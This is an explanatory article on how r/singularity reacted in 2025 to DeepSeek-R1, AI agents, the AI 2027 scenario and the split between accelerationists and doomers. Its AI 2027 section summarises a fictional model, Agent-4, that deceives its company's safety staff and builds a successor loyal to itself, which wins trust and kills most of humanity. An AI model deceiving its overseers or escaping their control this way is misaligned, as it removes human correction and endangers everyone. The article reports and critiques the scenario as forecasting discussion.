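# r/singularity in 2025: DeepSeek, AI 2027 and GPT-5

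## What is r/singularity, and how can its mood be known?

r/singularity is a subreddit: a forum on the website Reddit with its own subject, rules and volunteer moderators. Its subject is the singularity, a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. Its membership in 2025 ran to more than three million, and its users spent much of the year arguing over a handful of events. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers) with open weights, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. April brought *AI 2027*, a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. All through the year companies put out agents, AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps by using a browser, code or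 other tools. In August OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched GPT-5.

Some terms come up in nearly every thread. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A user's timeline is their estimate of when AGI or superhuman AI will arrive. An accelerationist wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible, and may dismiss anyone who wants to slow it down as a "decel". A doom-concerned user thinks advanced AI may kill or disempower humanity, and is called a "doomer" by opponents.

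In the spring of 2024, the forum's description of itself was compatible with both accelerationist and doom-concerned views. It said that the community studies the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, and predicts it will happen in the near future. It also said that "deliberate action ought to be taken to ensure that the Singularity benefits humanity". Accelerationists can agree with this because it treats superintelligence as near and potentially beneficial. Doom-concerned users can also agree, since the call for deliberate action implies that the benefit isn't guaranteed.

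The wording is close to the usual definition of singularitarianism, a movement that took shape around 2000, and the double attitude is at least as old. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote down the movement's principles that year and co-founded an institute to pursue them, at first wanted to hasten the singularity. Within eight months he had begun to worry that great intelligence would not bring benevolence. The forum's page also gave differing dates for the singularity. The futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated about 2045, while the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected it before 2030.

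### From a small forum to millions of members

The forum dates from January 2008, and for well over a decade few people joined it. The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*, a page in a directory of online communities, gives figures for most years that appear to be the number of members added: between 5,000 and 8,000 a year from 2013 to 2018, 42,000 in 2021, 1.6 million in 2023, 1.8 million in 2024 and 342,000 in 2025. They could not be total membership, because the same page puts that at roughly 4.0 million in November 2026, and the forum would not have shrunk from 1.8 million to 342,000 and then grown to 4 million within two years.

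Other counts fit that reading. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) recorded more than 955,000 members in the middle of 2023, and the forum's own page showed 2.26 million in the spring of 2024. A dated copy of *Subreddits Similar To*, a list from the keyword-alert service Notifier, gave 3,809,357 members on 9 January 2026. Subtracting the 342,000 who joined during 2025 leaves about 3.5 million at the start of that year. This last figure is inferred from two sources but should be right to within a hundred thousand or so.

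The forum grew by about a tenth in 2025. It had grown much faster in the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January 2025 the newcomers from those years vastly outnumbered the futurists who were there before them.

Membership is a poor guide to who takes part, however, because joining a subreddit takes one click and many who join never return. In September 2025, Tubefilter (2025) reported that Reddit was replacing the member count on each subreddit's page with counts of visitors and contributions. Social Media Today quoted the company's reason, that people "don't need to be a member of a community to post or comment". The active group can be very small compared with the membership. In the sample that Qi and colleagues drew from the first half-year after ChatGPT, r/singularity had more comments about AI than any of the other 387 subreddits. Those 6,797 comments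 came from 2,674 people, or one author for every 360 members, though the sample surely missed many commenters.

### What a visitor sees

Anyone with an account can post a link, an image or text, and other users vote it up or down. The post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. A visitor can sort the forum by "new", which shows the latest posts first, or by "top", which shows the highest scores over some period, but the usual view is "hot", which weighs score against age. The ranking code that Reddit made public until 2017 used the logarithm of the score, so the first ten votes counted as much as the next ninety. A post with a score of 1,000 ranked equally with a post that scored 100 and was submitted twelve and a half hours later. Reddit no longer publishes its formula. If the current one is similar, the few people online in a post's first hour strongly influence whether other users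 ever see it.

Users also vote on comments, and the favoured ones rise to the top of the thread, where most readers stop. The number of comments is harder to interpret than the score, because disagreement produces more comments than agreement does.

Moderators act both before and after users vote. Reddit's *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet*, a company statement from late 2025, says communities can make their own rules on top of Reddit's. Those of r/singularity were brief in 2024: stay on topic, do not advertise, be respectful, and discussion posts are welcome. Such short rules leave much to moderators' judgment, and visitors rarely learn how moderators have used it. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that moderators of the rival subreddit r/accelerate had banned over 100 users before announcing it. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and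 Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 849,603 posts from twenty other AI subreddits but had to leave out about 181,000, more than a fifth, because they had been removed or deleted.

For these reasons, a top post can't be treated as a poll of the members. Suppose a gloomy post about jobs reaches a score of 3,500. That equals 0.1% of the membership at the start of 2025, and some of the voters will not have been members. The score could come from 3,600 upvotes and 100 downvotes, which is close to consensus, or from 8,500 and 5,000, which shows strong disagreement. People also upvote for different reasons, such as believing a claim, wanting others to see a piece of news, or enjoying a joke. Jokes are a large part of what gets posted. Among the posts that The Hive Index sorted by label in late 2026, twenty were memes or "shitposting" and eleven were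 discussion. A high score does show that a post pleased or interested enough of the people present that day, and that many others then saw it.

The subreddit's users are also unrepresentative of the public. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of a neighbouring subreddit, cites earlier findings that Reddit's users skew young, male, white and educated. r/singularity presumably skews further, towards people who already care when the singularity will come.

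### Threads, digests and the press

The best evidence of the forum's mood is a surviving thread with its date, score, number of comments and text. Even this is imperfect, because scores keep changing after a thread is copied, users delete what they regret, and people tend to link to and preserve the dramatic threads. The forum also holds a yearly thread of predictions about AGI and the singularity, which reached its tenth edition at the end of 2025. It is the closest thing the forum has to a survey, though only people who want to put a date on record take part.

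When a thread is unavailable, there is sometimes a machine-made digest, which needs to be read more sceptically than its tidy format suggests. One website produces a page for each day of r/singularity. Its New Year's Day edition, *r/singularity ·Thursday, January 1, 2026* (2026), covers 21 threads, with zeros where scores and comment counts would normally appear. For 15 of the threads, the program had no comments to summarise. For one of these, about technology trends, the program reported this but still generated a reaction, that the community "typically engages with such predictions by debating feasibility". That may not reflect anything written on the forum. The other six summaries may rest on real comments, but they use phrases such as "Commenters generally agreed" without giving a count, and only one, on a chip-making machine, quotes a commenter at all. The edition for 27 December, *r/singularity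 ·Saturday, December 27, 2025* (2025), has the same format.

Another kind of digest, the emailed *Reddit AI* (2025), combines posts from several AI subreddits, so a mood it describes may come from r/OpenAI or from no single forum. Both kinds of digest are fair evidence that a thread existed and of what it was about, but they are nearly worthless as evidence of how people reacted to it.

Journalists at least read the comments they quote, but they usually choose a few vivid ones, and their labels depend on what they are comparing. In an article about r/accelerate, Latin Times counted r/singularity among "more skeptical tech forums". That is reasonable in comparison with r/accelerate, which was founded to be pro-AI, but r/singularity is hardly skeptical compared with most of Reddit, since its description predicts superintelligence in the near future.

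### What researchers have measured

Academic studies avoid relying on hand-picked quotations by counting thousands of posts, but few cover r/singularity in 2025. The closest is *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 230,576 posts from 39 subreddits between November 2022 and June 2025. Five paid annotators labelled each post in a sample as showing trust in generative AI, distrust, both or neither. The researchers used the 2,227 posts on which at least three annotators agreed to train and test models that could label the rest. Trust was modestly more common than distrust over the whole period.

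r/singularity is in that sample, but it is hard to get back out. It supplied 9,111 posts, about 4 percent of the total, and the headline results pool all 39 forums. The filter was also severe. It started from 77,729 posts on r/singularity and discarded any without a keyword for generative AI or without body text, which means that the bare links and images went. The data stop on 30 June, five weeks or so before GPT-5.

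A deeper problem is that the categories fit the subreddit poorly. Pessianzadeh and colleagues count a belief that AI is competent as a form of trust and a belief that it is malevolent as a form of distrust. A user worried about doom typically fears AI because it is becoming so competent, and would register as both. Someone who thinks the technology is a dud would register as distrustful, and so might someone who thinks it will end the world, even though they are on opposite sides of most arguments on r/singularity.

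Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) also used r/singularity's latest 500 posts, along with those of ten other subreddits, in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*. They were studying how people turn to chatbots for comfort, and they ignored votes, so their work doesn't measure the forum's mood. The older study by Qi and colleagues does cover attitudes, and it found that tech-centred subreddits, including r/singularity, were more polarised about AI than the others. Its data end in June 2023, before most of the 2025 membership had joined.

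The remaining study, by Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2026), has the best design for measuring how a launch changes opinion, but it does not include r/singularity. The researchers searched Reddit for forums devoted to the companies and chatbots named on a public leaderboard, and ended up with twenty, including r/ChatGPT, r/ClaudeAI and r/DeepSeek. After the removals, they had 668,063 posts from October 2022 to December 2025, 68 percent of them from two OpenAI forums. A language model identified the AI models mentioned in each post. If a post mentioned only one, a language model also labelled the writer's attitude to it as positive, neutral or negative.

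For each release the authors compared two windows of equal length, one before the date and one after. The length depended on how often the company releases models: 25 days for DeepSeek, 46 for OpenAI, 104 for Google and 131 for xAI, Elon Musk's company. The measure itself is a subtraction:

change = share of posts after release − share of posts before release

They calculated this change separately for positive and negative posts. If 30 percent of posts were negative before a launch and 40 percent after it, the change is +10 percentage points. They did the same for 236 recurring themes, such as complaints about price or about a forced upgrade. The subtraction matters because people on these forums complain at all times. Across the whole collection, 38 percent of the labelled posts were negative and 20 percent positive, so a rise in complaints after a launch is more informative than the fact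 that they outnumber praise. By this measure, the mood worsened after both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.

Three people labeled 150 posts by hand, which gives a check on the program's labels. The program did well overall, with a weighted F1 score of 0.82 (an average of accuracy measures on which 1 is perfect), and it caught nearly all the negative posts. It was less reliable when it labeled posts positive. The human majority chose a different label for about a third of those posts, so small changes in the share of positive posts deserve less weight.

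The study's design has other limits. Averaging over 46 days can hide a burst of anger on the first night. The study excludes image-only posts, which include many of Reddit's jokes, and it doesn't count comments. It also gives a post that nobody read the same weight as one at the top of the forum. Different people may also be posting before and after a launch, so a drop in the figures could come from newcomers' complaints even if the regulars' views haven't changed.

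It is useful as a comparison for r/singularity, but it can mislead in a predictable way. People on r/ChatGPT post mostly as customers, and they write negative posts when the service fails or a favourite model disappears. People on r/singularity also treat a launch as evidence about when AGI will arrive. A dull model disappoints an accelerationist who expected AGI next year but may relieve a user worried about doom, while a brilliant model can alarm the worried user as much as it delights the accelerationist. A program that sorts posts by attitude to the product would miss most of that disagreement, even if someone ran it on r/singularity.

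## How did users react to DeepSeek-R1 and the year's AI agents?

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Until then, OpenAI's o1 had no serious rival among reasoning models, and OpenAI showed customers only summaries of the model's reasoning. R1 came close to o1, showed its reasoning in full and had open weights. AI News' *DeepSeek R1* (2025) reported that R1 scored 79.8 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, while o1 scored 79.2. In *On DeepSeek's r1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the quality of R1's answers was still "a notch below" o1's.

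*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) explains how DeepSeek trained R1. The company started from V3, a general-purpose model it had released in late December 2024, and set it problems whose answers a program can check. The model wrote several attempts at each problem, and DeepSeek trained it to favour the ones that scored better than the others. It was given no examples of good reasoning at this stage, but it began to write longer workings and recheck its steps. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. The workings were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added some worked examples and further training, and released the result as R1.

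### What the $5.6 million paid for

People called R1 cheap in two senses and often confused them. One was the price of using it. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. Users in some threads said o1 cost fifty times as much, but that ratio holds only for input that the service has recently processed and stored.

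The other was the cost of building it, for which the popular answer was $5.6 million. That figure belongs to V3. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 took the hours of chip time used in training and multiplied them by an assumed rental price:

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

The report states that this figure covers only the official training of V3, not the earlier research and trial runs. Because the figure assumes rented chips, it also leaves out the cost of buying them, and it doesn't cover the training that turned V3 into R1.

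Sceptics cited Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, who believed that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which American export rules were supposed to keep out of China. Even if Wang was right, the $5.6 million could still be accurate, since DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips of a less restricted type for the V3 run, and a company can own far more chips than one run needs. But if he was right, many people were wrong to conclude that anyone with $5.6 million could do the same.

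OpenAI raised another doubt on 29 January, when it suggested that DeepSeek had improperly trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, OpenAI had paid some of the real cost of R1. Mercer and colleagues wrote a few days later that they knew of no confirmation.

### The first ten days on Reddit

The only available source for r/singularity's threads from these days is AI News, a newsletter with summaries written by a language model. It pooled r/singularity with six other subreddits, including r/OpenAI, r/ChatGPT and r/ClaudeAI, without marking which thread came from which, so any thread in the table below may come from one of the others. The first three rows are from the edition for 17–20 January, and the rest are from the edition for 24–27 January, *DeepSeek #1 on US App Store, Nvidia stock tanks -17%* (2025).

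| Thread title, some shortened | Score | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| He himself built the hype but it got out of control | 1,243 | 135 |
| OpenAI's Marketing Circus | 357 | 214 |
| It just happened! DeepSeek-R1 is here! | 250 | 103 |
| Nvidia Bubble Bursting | 627 | 245 |
| Was this about DeepSeek? | 540 | 203 |
| DeepSeek R1 is 25x cheaper than o1 | 355 | 111 |
| "Every model has censorship" is an ignorant argument | 179 | 146 |

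This digest is better than the daily pages on r/singularity because it gives scores and credits many opinions to particular commenters. It still has careless errors. The program filed a thread about an octopus-inspired robot arm under DeepSeek and censorship, and it dated Nvidia's January peak to 2023.

On the day R1 came out, the highest-scoring thread across the seven subreddits in that edition was about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He had just told his followers that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month. Commenters complained that Altman had fed the expectations he was now trying to cool. Some mocked r/singularity by name for its optimistic timelines and said that it and r/OpenAI were getting hard to tell apart. The R1 launch thread had a fifth of the score. It had only hours to collect votes before the edition closed, but Altman's post was from the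 same day.

The launch thread was mostly practical. Commenters liked the idea of running a model on their own machines without sending data to a company, and they argued about what hardware R1 needed. Some thought it required a great deal of equipment, while others answered that a version would run on a single gaming graphics card. Both were right, because the full R1 has 671 billion parameters, while the versions that fit on a gaming card were smaller models from other developers that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Commenters also wondered why nobody had found such a simple training method earlier.

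Users were more enthusiastic on r/LocalLLaMA, a subreddit for people who run models at home. A thread there celebrating "o1 performance at ~1/50th the cost" scored 668. Some commenters objected to the label "open source" because DeepSeek had not released its training data. Mercer and colleagues make the same objection and prefer "open weights".

The wider public noticed R1 a week after its release. On 27 January DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT to become the top free app on Apple's US chart, as Android Authority's *DeepSeek passes ChatGPT, is now the top free app in the US* (2025) reported. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent that day, a loss of nearly $600 billion, because investors feared that good models would need fewer chips. Many commenters in the Nvidia thread called the fall a chance to buy, arguing that cheaper models would bring more companies into AI and raise demand for chips. Mowshowitz's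 *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* quotes an observer who found it telling that investors had ignored the release and panicked days later.

Users had little sympathy for Altman. In one thread, they discussed his remark that copying something known to work is easier than doing something new and risky, which they took as a dig at DeepSeek. Commenters replied that OpenAI had built its own models on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published, and on large amounts of copyrighted text. Users had therefore already made this argument when OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying two days later. Mowshowitz, in *DeepSeek Don't Panic*, called the accusation "obviously very funny" before asking whether it was true.

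In the thread on R1's price and coding scores, commenters pointed out that nobody outside DeepSeek could check the company's claims about hardware. Some suspected that an organised campaign was behind the large number of posts about DeepSeek.

The censorship thread had the most comments relative to its score, which usually indicates disagreement. The poster argued that Chinese censorship is far worse than the refusals of American chatbots because it protects a government from criticism. Several commenters answered that American models also avoid subjects that are politically awkward at home. Others thought open weights made the question moot, since anyone could run the model without DeepSeek's filters. Mercer and colleagues likewise reported that the censorship seemed to disappear when people ran the model locally. That was too hopeful, since the search company Perplexity retrained R1 in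 February to remove its evasions on Chinese politics.

Accelerationists could also argue that China was only months behind and would take the lead if the United States slowed down. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that America should race ahead. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he also said that V3 and R1 were roughly what one would expect from the falling cost of AI.

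If Amodei was right about the trend, R1 was a poor reason to shorten a timeline that already assumed falling costs. Users who had believed that only the richest American companies could build a reasoning model had a better reason to shorten theirs. It is unknown how many r/singularity users changed their dates because of R1. The forum's yearly prediction thread went up about three weeks before R1 came out, and by the next one users had eleven months of other releases to consider.

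OpenAI responded to R1. On 31 January it released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model it had planned before R1 appeared, and cut its prices for small reasoning models by 63 percent. According to AI News (2025), Altman told users in a question session on Reddit that OpenAI would show more of its models' reasoning, and credited R1 with changing his mind.

### Why the counts disagree

Studies of the reaction elsewhere on Reddit got results that seem to conflict. Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared posts before and after each release and got their worst result for R1, with the share of positive posts falling by 8.1 percentage points and the share of negative posts rising by 16.0. *Analyzing User Perceptions of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Reddit* (Katta, 2025) found that 54 percent of 10,733 comments were positive and 26 percent were negative.

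The first result mainly reflects annoyance among people who wanted to use R1 but couldn't because the service was crowded. Posts that mentioned only a DeepSeek model rose from 119 in the 25 days before the release to 2,253 in the 25 days after, and many of the new ones complained of errors, downtime and failed access. Among the themes that grew most, posts comparing R1 with other models were the most favourable.

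The baseline is weak because it includes only 119 earlier posts, and newcomers to the subject must have written most of the later ones. The study judged only posts that named a single model, so a post praising R1 by saying it matched o1 would not have counted.

Katta's 54 percent measures how positive the comments were, while the other figure measures how sentiment changed, and a forum can be mostly positive just after its mood has worsened. The samples also differ, since Katta chose threads by hand, on subjects that included copyright and home hardware as well as DeepSeek, and only 61 percent of the comments date from the first quarter of 2025. Katta names no subreddits in describing the sampling, so the description doesn't show whether any of the comments came from r/singularity.

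The measuring tool probably matters most. Katta used VADER, a program that looks up each word in a list of positive and negative words and combines their scores. VADER is likely to call "It would be great if the server worked" positive because it contains "great", though a human reader would recognise a complaint. Rahimzadeh and colleagues used a language model, which could process the whole sentence. Katta reports that VADER was 97.7 percent accurate on a separate set of labelled texts, which is hard to believe for Reddit comments. The three people who labelled posts for Rahimzadeh and colleagues had an agreement score of only 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement.

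A third study helps separate the effect of the sentiment tool from that of the sample. *Understanding user perceptions of DeepSeek* (2026) applied VADER to 7,400 posts on r/DeepSeek from January to May 2025 and rated 47 percent of them positive and 24 percent negative. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also drew on r/DeepSeek, so the choice of forum can't explain the whole difference in results. Some of it may come from the longer period, which gives the bad first weeks less weight.

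Interest in DeepSeek faded quickly. Activity on r/DeepSeek declined from February to May. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) tracked mentions of five model families on the social network and found that mentions of DeepSeek peaked highest, then dropped to a low, steady level.

### Agents from Operator to ChatGPT agent

Reddit users were already arguing about agents in the week R1 came out. The "Marketing Circus" thread attacked talk of imminent "PhD-level super-agents". Some commenters replied that the newest models already did many tasks better than the average person, while others said the models still lacked common sense and reliability.

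A smaller thread in the same pooled digest (score 200, 46 comments) showed a video of an agent applying for jobs by itself. Much of the discussion was about side effects. Commenters expected employers to be overwhelmed by applications and to automate their screening in response, perhaps with traps that only a machine would fall for. They also worried that agents would invent qualifications.

No one measured how r/singularity received most of the year's agents. Rahimzadeh and colleagues studied model releases, so they left out products such as Operator, deep research and ChatGPT agent. They also left out Manus, because its maker was not one of the nine companies they followed. Of these agents, only Claude 4 has a figure for user reaction, and it comes from other subreddits.

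OpenAI released Operator on 23 January, three days after R1. It used a web browser by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, and could fill in a form or order groceries. OpenAI reported that it completed 38 percent of the tasks on a test of everyday computer use, compared with about 72 percent for people. Deep research followed on 2 February. It searched the web and wrote a report with citations. OpenAI said this took "tens of minutes", compared with many hours for a person. Mercer and colleagues mentioned speculation that R1 had pushed OpenAI to hurry its next release, but thought it was too early to judge.

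Operator and deep research were at first available only to subscribers who paid $200 a month, so in the first weeks most people discussing them had to rely on demonstrations and other users' accounts. R1 was free, so anyone in a thread could try it when the servers were up and report back.

Access was also a problem with Manus, which a Chinese start-up launched by invitation only in early March. It could plan a task such as comparing properties or screening CVs and carry it out on a cloud computer while the user did something else. Some of the press called it a second DeepSeek, but that was an exaggeration, because DeepSeek had trained its own model and given away the weights, while Manus ran largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude.

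On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude 4 and opened Claude Code to the public after a limited preview. Claude Code is an agent that reads and edits the files of a software project and runs commands to test its changes. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found the best reception in their study, with positive posts rising by 5.3 points and negative posts falling by 10.5. Talk of coding and automation replaced vaguer talk of productivity, but complaints about prices and usage limits also grew.

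Part of that improvement was relief. Users had spent the previous weeks complaining about declining quality and an expensive new subscription, so the starting point was low. The evidence that Claude Code caused the rest is only suggestive. Claude Code came up in 13 of 100 sampled posts from before the release and 64 of 100 from after, but the earlier posts came from shrinking themes and the later posts from growing ones, which would exaggerate the rise. The explanation is still plausible, because a programmer could give the agent a real task and see the same afternoon whether the code ran.

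OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July, combining Operator's control of a browser with deep research's reading and report writing. The agent had its own virtual computer and needed the user's permission for steps such as purchases. OpenAI also offered it to subscribers on the $20 plan, so many more people could test it than had tried Operator in January. Altman called it experimental and advised against using it for anything high-stakes. His warning fit *AI 2027*'s April prediction that the year's agents would be impressive but unreliable.

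## What did users dispute about AI 2027, and why did the forum divide?

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned from OpenAI the year before because he no longer trusted the company to handle AGI responsibly. His co-authors included the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. Kokotajlo was already known for forecasting because of a 2021 post on what AI would look like by 2026. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the post had got nearly everything right. Among the exceptions he listed, American limits on chip exports and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy had come sooner than Kokotajlo predicted. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within a few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*.

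### What happens in the scenario

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its rivals. In mid-2025 companies advertise agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a budget, but the agents bungle tasks and few people use them. Specialised coding agents do better and begin to change programmers' work. By early 2026 OpenBrain is improving its algorithms 50 percent faster than it could without its own AI. Later that year the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

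In January 2027 a new model, Agent-2, triples the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. Chinese spies steal it in February. By March OpenBrain is running many thousands of copies of an AI that codes better than any person. In September another model, Agent-4, surpasses every human at AI research. OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that it is deceiving them, someone leaks their findings to the press, and a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

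AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because China is close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself. The successor wins the government's trust and, in 2030, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and builds new models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, though a very small group ends up with enormous power.

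AI 2027 is more confident in its forecasts up to the end of 2026, which mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, the scenario depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which nobody had been able to observe.

### The objections, and where they come from

No r/singularity thread about *AI 2027* is available, even in a digest. The AI News edition for 3–4 April, *not much happened today* (2025), selected only seven threads from r/singularity and seven other subreddits, so the scenario's absence doesn't show that r/singularity ignored it. The objections below come from Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk. Users of r/singularity may well have made the same objections, but there is no way to tell which were popular there.

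The title misled many people about the dates. The authors chose 2027 because it was the most likely single year, or mode. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the event was as likely as not to have happened, were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028 at publication, and his co-authors' were later still. The median is later than the mode because the event can't happen before today but could be delayed by decades. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 an 18 percent chance, 2028 14 percent, 2029 10 percent and 2030 8 percent, with 5 percent for anything earlier and the rest spread over later years. The mode is 2027, the median is 2030, and the chance that the event happens by the end of 2027 is 23 percent.

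Alexander's subtitle, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", warned that the date was uncertain, but few people who heard about the scenario second-hand would have seen it. Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, spoke to Kokotajlo for the New York Times, under a headline that began "The Forecast for 2027?" and continued "Total A.I. Domination". The scenario also described the events of 2027 as "roughly our median guess". This referred to how quickly AI would go from doing a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything, but a hurried reader could easily take it as a median for the year itself.

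A more technical objection was that the forecast behind the story was unsound even as an estimate of what was plausible. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* went through the authors' calculations, which relied on the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI can complete about half the time. In one version of the forecast, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time *d*, then all the doublings that could ever happen add up to

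d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = d ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10d

If the first doubling takes six months and later ones shrink at the assumed rate, the time horizon becomes infinite in five years. That result depends mostly on the assumption that doublings shrink, and very little on whether today's AI can manage tasks of a minute or an hour.

AI 2027 based the assumption on the idea that later doublings in task length may be easier, since someone who can finish a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a two-year one. It also gave weight to a version in which each doubling takes the same time. Lifland checked the critique for errors before it was published and released a revised model on 8 June. The critic thought the revision met some of the objections but left most unanswered. The critique seriously weakened the claim that detailed modelling had pointed to 2027, though it didn't show that 2027 was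 impossible.

Other critics doubted that an AI good at coding would become good at research in general. Code is easy to test, and a model can practise on problems with known answers, while a researcher has to decide which problems are worth the time. One critic said AI 2027 relied on benchmarks only because they were available. The scenario does treat the two abilities separately. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the top human experts at building and running experiments, but only as good at choosing them as a scientist in the bottom quarter of OpenBrain's staff.

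AI 2027 also defines the speed-up more modestly than some readers assumed. The speed-up includes the time spent waiting for experiments to run, and it applies only to algorithms, which AI 2027 estimates account for about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power, so improving algorithms 50 percent faster would make AI progress as a whole about 25 percent faster. AI 2027 also predicts diminishing returns. At a hundred times the normal speed, AI could do five to ten years of research in 18 to 37 days, but it would then hit the same limits that people would have hit years later.

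AI 2027 gives little support for its hardest step, in which the AI's judgment about what to study goes from below average for OpenBrain's scientists to better than anyone's between January and September 2027. It cites trends for coding and test scores, but nothing comparable for judgment.

Some readers disliked how the scenario portrayed China. In the Hacker News thread *AI 2027* (2025), which had 949 points and 621 comments, one commenter called it "very sinophobic" for suggesting that Chinese companies would keep falling behind unless they stole. They cited DeepSeek and Manus as evidence of real innovation. Someone replied that depicting a contest between the US and China didn't mean wanting China to lose.

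AI 2027 attributes China's lag mostly to chips. In the scenario, American export controls leave China with about 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI, and its leading company, DeepCent, does "very impressive work" about six months behind OpenBrain. That gap was reasonable in April 2025, because R1 had followed the preview of OpenAI's o1 by four months. The critics had a better case against the claim that China would also fall behind on algorithms. DeepSeek had just become famous for its algorithms, and because it published its methods, American companies could learn from them too.

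AI 2027 explains its takeover ending without assuming that the AI starts out hostile. A company writes down how its model should behave and trains the model to match, but can't look inside to confirm that the training worked. A model that learns to look honest to its testers can score the same as one that learns to be honest. Agent-4 comes to care about succeeding at its research and treats human control as an obstacle. AI 2027 lists an AI's goals as one source of uncertainty, and an accelerationist can fairly say that a vivid story makes one possibility feel like the likely one. The managed slowdown does little to correct that, because it still begins with an AI that has deceived its makers.

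Some critics suspected the authors' motives. *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a critique that a LessWrong user reposted with comments, treated the scenario as effectively propaganda for OpenAI, since it shows a company much like OpenAI building the most important technology in history. The user replied with a footnote in which the authors denied hoping for a self-fulfilling prophecy: "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" The user pointed out that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety. He had also refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result, so it is hard to believe he was secretly promoting OpenAI.

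The critic then argued, more convincingly, that a person can quit a company over one serious disagreement and still share most of its assumptions. *AI 2027* does assume much of what OpenAI's leaders believed: that bigger language models would lead to AI that improves itself, that coding was the way to get there, and that one company would be clearly ahead. Those assumptions could be wrong even if the authors were sincere.

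### How the forecast fared

AI 2027 was broadly right about mid-2025. General-purpose agents such as ChatGPT agent were unreliable, the better ones were expensive at first, and programmers got more from coding agents than most people got from personal assistants. This was fairly easy to predict, since Operator had already been out for more than two months when AI 2027 was published. The scenario's figures were too optimistic. AI 2027 predicted that agents would score 65 percent by mid-2025 on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use. Operator had scored 38 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61 percent at the end of September, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 65 percent in late November.

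The AI 2027 team's forecasts moved later during 2025. In November Kokotajlo gave his forecast as "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. At the end of December the team released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its April model had, mainly because the new model predicted less help from AI in the years before that point.

The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to April 3, 2026* (2026) reports that the AI 2027 team then moved its forecasts about a year and a half earlier over three months, because time horizons were growing faster and coding agents were doing well in real use. Taking a year and a half off "around 2030" gives roughly the middle of 2028, close to Kokotajlo's median when the scenario came out. The comparison is loose, since the forecasts concern slightly different milestones. Still, people who announced in late 2025 that the team had given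 up on short timelines were making too much of one revision.

### The case for speed and the case for caution

Unlike people who think AI is overhyped, accelerationists and users worried about doom mostly agree that superhuman AI could come soon. They disagree about whether anyone should try to slow it down.

The accelerationists' best argument is that delaying AI means more deaths. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from diseases that much more capable science might cure. Accelerationists also hope for an end to compulsory work, because machines would produce enough for everyone. Hopes like these were common on r/singularity before 2025. A copy of the forum's page from one day in spring 2024 includes Sam Altman's wish to "cure every disease" and a user's hope that AGI would organise a lifetime of photographs and perhaps let them relive the memories. Many accelerationists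 also argue that slowing down would mean losing the lead to China.

Some of them organised against the other side. The physicist Guillaume Verdon started effective accelerationism (e/acc), and the investor Lonsdale described it in *Ep 76* of his podcast as a "cultural counterforce to the degrowth and doomer movements".

Doom-concerned users can want the cures just as badly, but they answer that a delayed cure can still arrive, whereas extinction is permanent. They also point out that companies can't yet verify what goals their models have, and that competition pushes each company to release models before they are ready.

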